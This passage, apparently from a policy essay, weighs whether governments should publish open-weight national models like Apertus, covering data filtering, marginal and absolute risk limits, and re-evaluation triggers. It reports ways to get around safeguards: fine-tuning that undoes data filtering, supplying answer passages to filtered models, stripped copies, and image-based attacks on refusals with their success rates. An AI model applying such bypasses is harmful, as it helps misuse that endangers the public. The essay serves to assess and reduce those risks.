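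The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part for an attacker would be finding suitable text. The WMDP questions and documents cost their creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Assembling it would be a serious obstacle for a lone amateur but not for a state.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal handling of harmful topics helped, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages. However, an attacker who already has the right passage could read it themselves, so the model would mainly help by explaining or applying it.

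Later work supports the basic finding. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which undoing the filtering took orders of magnitude more computation than undoing other safeguards. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, filtering also had a stronger effect on larger models. It isn't clear whether this holds for models trained on proteins instead of text.

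Filtering training data seems to work better against some dangers than others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that it works for whole fields of science but not for narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as toxic language. It might not work against hacking at all, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filters make mistakes and can lower the quality of a dataset. Tse and colleagues still count filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models, but advise developers not to rely on it alone.

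With better tools, future filters might delete a few sentences from a biology paper and keep the rest. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that estimates how much each token of training text contributed to a skill. Its developers took one of the filtered models, taught it some of the missing biology and then used the software to choose which tokens to remove. Removing those tokens raised the model's error on the biology questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing tokens at random.

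A public team that trains its own model could filter its training data, whereas a team that adapts Qwen or Llama inherits whatever that model has already learned. Filtering would take little compute. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, it took 0.83% of the compute used for training, and the share falls as models grow because filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it would be about 0.08%. Languages are a bigger problem for Apertus, since a list of English keywords would miss a dangerous document in Korean.

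Judged by marginal risk, though, filtering Apertus would prevent little misuse today, because someone who wants help misusing biology can use an unfiltered Qwen. The immediate benefit would be to show that the method works in a large multilingual model, which might persuade companies to use it. Filtering would also give the Swiss team a reason to be confident about the model's biological risk that doesn't depend on what companies have already published.

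### Whether other projects already provide this

The *Deep Ignorance* experiments used DCLM, an open collection of web text, and the design of Pythia, so they did not need a national model. The researchers have since released models for others to download. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the download page for the unfiltered version, lists 18 models, with 101 checkpoints from the main phase of training and 11 from the final phase.

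Researchers can already use Ai2's fully open OLMo models to study how an English-language model learns, so they don't need Apertus or Prelude for that. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer, usually within seconds. Prelude's data comes partly from Ai2, Nvidia and other developers outside government.

The benefit of a public model, like its risk, is only what it adds to the models that already exist. Apertus adds training data in far more languages and a fully documented model more than twice the size of the largest OLMo. Researchers can also use it to check whether a finding about OLMo is true of models in general or results from Ai2's particular methods. That check is valuable, but a tenth fully open model trained mainly on the same English text would add much less.

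OLMo also depends partly on government support. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia pledged $152 million to support Ai2's open models, about half of it public money. If every government assumed that non-profit groups would do this work anyway, some of those groups might be unable to continue.

### Building a model or adapting one

Most governments could get a national model far more cheaply by adapting a corporate one. Lu and colleagues, who include members of the Apertus and SEA-LION projects, collected figures for the final training runs. The costs below assume $2 per processor-hour, the rate implied by their estimate for OLMo.

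| Model | Method | Processor-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B | From scratch | 6,000,000 | $12 million |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | From scratch | 1,376,000 | $2.75 million |
| SEA-LION v3 70B | Adapted from Llama | 76,000 | $152,000 |
| SEA-LION 9B | Adapted from Gemma | 1,350 | $2,700 |

Training Apertus took about 80 times as many processor-hours as adapting a Llama model of the same size. That figure understates the difference in cost, because Apertus used a more expensive processor and the figure covers only the final run, not failed experiments. The research group Epoch AI estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of the final run, so Apertus would have cost $14 million to $48 million before salaries.

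AI Singapore trained its first models from scratch partly because the licence of Meta's original Llama did not allow commercial use. By the time it started on version 2, better models with permissive licences were available, and the team did not have enough legally usable text to compete on its own. For version 4, it reduced the model from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion because users in the region wanted a model that was cheaper to run.

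Adapting a corporate model can provide the language skills and much of the quality, but not documented training data or the chance to filter it. A country that also wants these can adapt a fully open model, as AI Singapore did with Apertus. One expensive project can then serve many countries. Dividing Apertus's $12 million cost among its 70 known deployments gives about $170,000 each, slightly more than AI Singapore spent on processors for its largest Llama adaptation. This figure will fall if more people build on Apertus.

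Training a model from scratch also gives a country experienced engineers, which was Singapore's main motive in 2022. Schlag (2026), who co-leads Apertus, lists teaching the next generation among the reasons to build. But a country gains those engineers whether or not it releases the model, so this benefit is not a reason to release it. The same is partly true of use by public offices, since Ticino could have received Apertus under a private agreement. AI Singapore's fully documented version, however, depended on the Swiss team publishing both the weights and the data.

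## When the comparison with existing models stops being reassuring

A government that publishes a weak model relies on stronger corporate models staying available (premise 4 of the argument) and on a comparison that considers one release at a time. Either can prove unreliable, but the danger is much greater for a public model nearly as capable as the best corporate open-weight models than for one as far behind as Apertus.

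### Small steps that add up

Suppose, with invented figures, that the best open model available lets an attacker succeed at a harmful task 10% of the time. Companies then publish ten models in turn, each two points better than the last. Every company compares its model only with the latest release and accepts a lead of up to three points. All ten models pass, and the attacker's success rate rises to 30%. If S₀ is the starting rate and S₁ to S₁₀ are the rates with each new model, the small leads add up to the whole increase:

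(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (S₁₀ − S₉) = S₁₀ − S₀ = 0.20

A fixed limit of 25% would have stopped the eighth release, which took the rate to 26%.

Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing their own open-weight model, gpt-oss, added only a little biological capability. But they urged developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of such releases could reach high or critical levels "even without any clear step change improvements". In biology, OpenAI defines "high" as giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. If progress continues at a similar pace, they wrote, even small open models might reach that level.

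The warning applies much less to a model that stays behind the company's. If a government published its own model after each of the ten company releases, always six points weaker, attackers would use the company's model every time. Their success rate would reach 30% whether or not the government published anything.

The argument that corporate open models are already stronger fails if a public model leads at something. For example, forty national models could each be the best tool for scams in a different small language. Because each would harm different victims, total harm would grow with each release even if every model were weaker overall than the corporate ones. The argument also fails if public and corporate models take turns in the lead, because the government would then be responsible for some of the advances in open models. And if a company trains a better model on a public team's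 published data, the public team has contributed to an advance that will appear only in the company's evaluation.

Evaluators can track the total by comparing every new model with the tools available on a fixed date. In the example, the tenth company model would show a gain of 20 points instead of two. But the government's tenth model, at 24%, would show a gain of 14 points even though its release changed nothing. A fixed baseline is therefore useful for judging how dangerous open models have become as a group, while a current baseline is useful for judging what one more release would change. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends have shifted the right threshold for release.

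### Companies that stop publishing

A company can quickly change course on open releases. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model with a private preview for selected partners, though it hoped to open later versions (Fortune, 2026). Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the model was not suitable for open release "in its current form", according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological capabilities had crossed the company's own "high risk" threshold. The essay also warned that Alibaba was signalling a more closed approach to Qwen, so the supply of open models might be shrinking.

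Meta then partly reversed its decision. In August, it released a smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release Muse Spark 1.2 as an open model within weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). In September, it would not say whether it would do the same with version 1.3 (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On 15 October, Meta released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Lambert thinks this was probably version 1.2 with extra safety training (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026).

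Meta says Muse Spark Open met the company's release thresholds, but Meta had not yet published the full evaluation report. Days earlier, it had introduced a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. Wang told reporters that Meta would usually keep its strongest models closed but planned to continue releasing good open ones, according to Yicai's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026).

Meta published open weights about six months after the first closed Muse Spark. If every company delayed its open releases this way, corporate open models would keep improving, but each would come out about six months later. Apertus would still be well behind them, because it now trails by about two years. But a public model that trails by only a few months, as K2-V2 reportedly did, could become the strongest model that anyone can download.

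#### Who keeps the baseline rising

Other companies kept up the supply of open models after Meta pulled back. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 key open-weight releases. Meta made four of the eight from 2023 and 2024 but none of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026.

Their motives are mostly commercial. *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, points out that Alibaba uses Qwen to attract cloud customers, DeepSeek gains a reputation among developers, and Nvidia sells more processors when models are cheap. If one company stops publishing, the others still have reasons to continue. But the article predicts that a company that takes the lead will tighten access, so the strongest open model may be the most likely to have a closed successor.

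Releases in late 2026 support the more optimistic view. Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A government that checked premise 4 in December would have found that companies on three continents had released new open weights within about six weeks.

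However, these models are not interchangeable. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 14 points higher than the next-best open models on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, so if Moonshot alone had kept it closed, the open baseline would have been 14 points lower.

The supply also depends heavily on China, whose companies produced nine of the ten releases that Lambert lists since January 2025. Lambert estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one in October. The Chinese government could therefore stop most of the strongest future releases at once by restricting publication. American policymakers could also reduce the supply. They debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

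New releases also raise the baseline for people with modest equipment. Meta says that Muse Spark Open runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, which together hold up to a terabyte of memory. Two of these are expensive for one person, but far cheaper than the rack of processors that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs. Mozilla found in September that the best open model that runs on a single server was ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best for a single graphics processor was 23 points below. If companies kept publishing very large models but stopped releasing small ones, a small publicly funded model could become the best choice for someone with a laptop.

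Stricter licences hardly change how much misuse existing corporate models make possible, because fraudsters will ignore the terms. Lambert explains that companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta to deploy Muse Spark Open, and that users must accept a usage policy and display the words "Built with Muse". Public offices have to follow such terms, so as corporate licences tighten, a public model with a permissive licence becomes more useful to lawful users without becoming more useful to criminals.

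#### Old weights and new ones

If every company stopped releasing open models, people would still have the ones already in circulation. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss alone more than three million times a month. The baseline would therefore stop rising, but it would not fall to its level before those releases.

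A public model would need time to overtake a baseline that had stopped rising. Let L be its lag in months and r its rate of progress, where 1 means that the public team improves as fast as the companies used to. The time to draw level is:

L ÷ r

If companies stopped publishing open models, Apertus, which lags them by 24 months, would take two years to catch up at the companies' old pace and four years at half that pace. A model four months behind would take four to eight months. The Swiss team would probably have time to notice that companies had stopped publishing and plan new tests, but the developers of the second model might already be preparing their next release.

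This estimate assumes that old models stay as useful as they were, but people keep improving them, as the developers of the first K2-Think did when they trained Qwen2.5 to reason. But an old model's training data doesn't cover software written later. A newer public model might therefore be better at finding flaws in a recent program even if it were weaker in general, although an attacker could give the old model the program's documentation. Evaluators would have to test both models on recent software to find out which is better at this.

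### Public programmes that aim to catch up

A public model could also become the best available through its own progress. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* names Japan, India, Germany and South Korea as countries building models from scratch and aiming for the frontier. The targets for Germany, South Korea and India come from official or project announcements in 2025, and Japan's comes from press reports that December.

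| Country | Programme | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | SOOFI, a consortium funded by the economy ministry | A model with about 100 billion parameters |
| South Korea | The government's competition for national models | At least 95% of the performance of leading global models |
| Japan | A planned company with SoftBank and Preferred Networks as partners | A model with about 1 trillion parameters |
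| India | BharatGen, led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay | Models with up to 1 trillion parameters |

Three of these targets are model sizes, and size is a poor guide to ability. Mistral Large 4 already has a trillion parameters but scored 20 points lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian and Japanese programmes could reach their targets and still be far behind the best corporate open-weight models. SOOFI's model would be less than 50% larger than Apertus.

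South Korea's 95% target is more significant because it concerns performance. Officials may measure it with other tests, but the Intelligence Index gives a rough idea of the level required. The best closed model scored 58 on version 5 in October, and 95% of that is about 55. A Korean model with that score would be nine points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it would be the strongest open model in the world if its developer published the weights. The government's goal is therefore incompatible with premise 1, at least while companies keep their best models closed.

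Xu and colleagues write that the Swiss model Apertus exists to close the gap in ability between fully open models and those whose developers publish only the weights, though they don't give a target date or score. The weakness they cite therefore describes the current model and isn't something they plan to keep in future ones.

Public programmes may miss their announced targets, and corporate models will improve in the meantime, so a public programme could improve every year for a decade without catching up. In August, the highest-scoring model in South Korea's competition was still 10 points behind Kimi K3.

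If a programme does catch up, its government could still have good reasons to publish, because the model would be more useful to schools, companies and researchers than Apertus is now. But the government would need the same kind of evidence as a leading company. Tse and colleagues recommend standardised evaluations and shared safety guidance for open releases that match the best closed models. For any that surpass them, they recommend the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. Their scale compares models with the best closed ones, so a government whose model leads only among open-weight models should choose a stricter level than the scale suggests.

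### A promise that is hard to withdraw

A team that publishes its early, weak models may find it hard to withhold a strong one later. Its funding agreement might require open release, and engineers and partner institutions may have joined because of that commitment. Other countries may have built services on the early versions and expect to receive the next. A minister who told taxpayers that the model belonged to everyone would struggle to justify withholding a later version.

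Apertus's developers are committed to full openness and also intend to close the gap with stronger models. If they close that gap, full openness may become harder to justify. Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should base decisions about openness on demonstrated safety, "not ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure".

Meta kept Muse Spark closed after releasing earlier models openly, and Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. These examples are only partly reassuring, because a company's managers can change a release plan on their own. OpenEuroLLM has 20 member institutions and an EU grant, so a similar change there would require many more people to agree.

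Early releases can also set a good precedent, such as the Swiss team's testing procedure, which can block a release. It is safer to develop that procedure on a model that probably can't help an attacker much than on one that might. Following the procedure will be harder when the results weigh against releasing a model that ministers have already promised to publish.

Funders can reduce the difficulty by making publication conditional from the start. They could promise to publish every version that passes agreed tests, and name the people who will judge the results. The agreement should also cover what happens to a model that fails. The team could offer it through a hosted service, give vetted researchers access, or delay its release.

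Withholding the weights of a fully open model gives little protection if the team publishes the data, code and training recipe, because a state with enough processors could use them to train the model again. A lone criminal could not, so withholding the weights would still protect against some actors. The agreement therefore needs separate decisions about the weights and the materials used to make them.

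One possible rule is for a publicly funded developer to delay releasing a model until a company has published an open model that is at least as capable at every dangerous task tested. The delay might be short, since Mozilla estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones. Critics could fairly object that this rule leaves the decision to the least cautious company. The rule also fails if every developer adopts it, because nobody would publish first, though some people would consider that a good outcome for dangerous capabilities.

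### Combining marginal and absolute limits

A government can protect itself against several of these problems by setting two limits for each severe task. Let S be an attacker's success rate with a stripped copy of the public model and B the rate with the best existing tool. If m is the largest acceptable lead and A the highest acceptable success rate, the model passes when:

S − B ≤ m and S ≤ A

With m at 3 points and A at 25%, the first seven models in the invented series pass. The eighth fails, although it improves on its predecessor by only two points. The absolute limit also makes the decision depend less on B, which evaluators may have measured badly.

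The difficult case is a model that exceeds the absolute limit but adds no risk beyond that of existing models. Suppose a company has published a model with a 30% success rate and a government has one with 27%. If the company's model is at least as good for every attacker and task, withholding the government's model prevents no misuse and deprives lawful users of its benefits. The government might still hesitate to release it, because the evaluators may have missed a task on which its model is better, and because a shared limit means little if each developer abandons it as soon as another does.

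Tse and colleagues take the stricter view. If a model crosses a "red line" for a danger such as biological weapons, they would suspend its release until developers have evaluated it again. For models with lower but still worrying risks, they suggest staged release, approved downloads or hosting. They would allow full publication only if the risk stayed broadly acceptable even after someone removed the safeguards or trained the model for harmful use.

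A government that wanted to keep some of the marginal argument could use the two limits like this:

| | Lead within the marginal limit | Lead above the marginal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate within the absolute limit | Publish | Weigh the added harm against the benefits |
| Success rate above the absolute limit | Delay while outside experts check the baseline and look for missed tasks | Keep the weights private |

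Apertus belongs in the first cell for home-made weapons, because the Swiss testers found that even its stripped copies offered no more help than the web. Fraud in Romansh may belong in the top right cell, because the model could give scammers a real advantage, but the possible damage is small enough to weigh against the benefits to speakers. Biology can't be placed yet, because the tests did not properly cover it.

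Absolute limits matter more as the whole field advances. If Apertus remains two years behind, its 2028 version will roughly match the best corporate open models of 2026. It would still add little to the baseline if companies had kept publishing open models. But the Swiss team could no longer say that the model was too weak to be dangerous, and their argument would depend entirely on premise 4.

The EU's AI Act already sets an absolute threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. This figure does not rise when somebody publishes a larger model, unlike the threshold in the American AI Diffusion Rule. Developers who exceed it also lose the Act's open-source exemptions, which, as Constantin notes, end where frontier models begin.

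Training Apertus 70B took about 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations, 71% of the limit. Training it on about 7 trillion more tokens would exceed the limit. A model with 400 billion parameters, like the one the European Commission wants, would exceed it after only about 4 trillion tokens if it used all its parameters on every token. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, so the limit is better used to decide when to run further tests than to judge whether a model is dangerous.

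### When to test again

Even a good evaluation becomes outdated. Tse and colleagues therefore propose "delta evaluation triggers", which are changes large enough to require new tests of the affected parts of a model. They list changes to the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use and agent abilities, and the way the developer releases the model. The move from Apertus 1.0 to 1.5 met three of the five:

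| Trigger | Change between Apertus 1.0 and 1.5 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one, including images and sound | Yes |
| Post-training | New training stages and an optional thinking mode | Yes |
| Architecture | Same design with a larger vocabulary | No |
| Tool use and agents | Higher scores on calling software tools at both sizes | Yes |
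| Release mode | Open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence both times | No |

The Swiss team ran new tests instead of relying on its old results. These were needed because, for example, the new version can read images, which no test of version 1.0 could have covered. On MM-SafetyBench, which uses pictures to get around a model's refusals, attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time against the smaller Apertus and 28.5% against the larger one. Xu and colleagues report 22.0% for a Qwen model of similar size and 18.0% for Gemma 4 12B.

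Other risks changed much less. Scores on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, rose by only about two points at each model size. A team with little money could use quick tests like this to decide where to spend more, as long as it did not treat a small change in knowledge as evidence about the risks from tool use or images.

The triggers leave room for judgement because Tse and colleagues don't define a "material" change. Apertus 1.5 can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as version 1.0, so a user could give it several long technical manuals in a single request. The architecture did not change, and context length is not on the list, but the increase could matter for someone who already has dangerous documents and wants help applying them.

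A model's abilities can also change after release without any change to its weights. When Apertus 1.5 came out, hosting companies let people use its thinking mode or its tools, but not both at once. Xu and colleagues describe this as a limitation of the serving software. Removing it might make Apertus better at long tasks. Evaluators should test thinking mode and tools together before a model is published, since people who run their own copies may not have to wait for hosting companies to support the combination.

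The most important omission is that all five triggers concern the developer's own model. None would require a new test if Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen or if several companies began to remove biological knowledge from their open models. For a government that relies on the marginal argument, such changes can matter as much as a new training method. It could add these triggers of its own:

- A leading company closes a model family that was part of the baseline.
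- No company has published a stronger open model of similar size for a year.
- The public model's lag falls below 12 months, either in general or at one dangerous task.
- An outsider's altered copy can do something dangerous that the original could not.

The 12-month figure is only an example, but it would separate the current models sensibly. Apertus lags by about two years, so it would not meet that trigger on general ability, while K2-V2 would have met it when it was released. The trigger about closed model families would have applied to both in April 2026, when Meta withheld Muse Spark.

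A government can't undo a release, so it has to check the triggers before each one. A comparison made when training starts may be a year old by the time the model is ready. The Swiss team would need to compare Apertus 2.0 with the corporate models available in 2027, not the ones it used for version 1.5.
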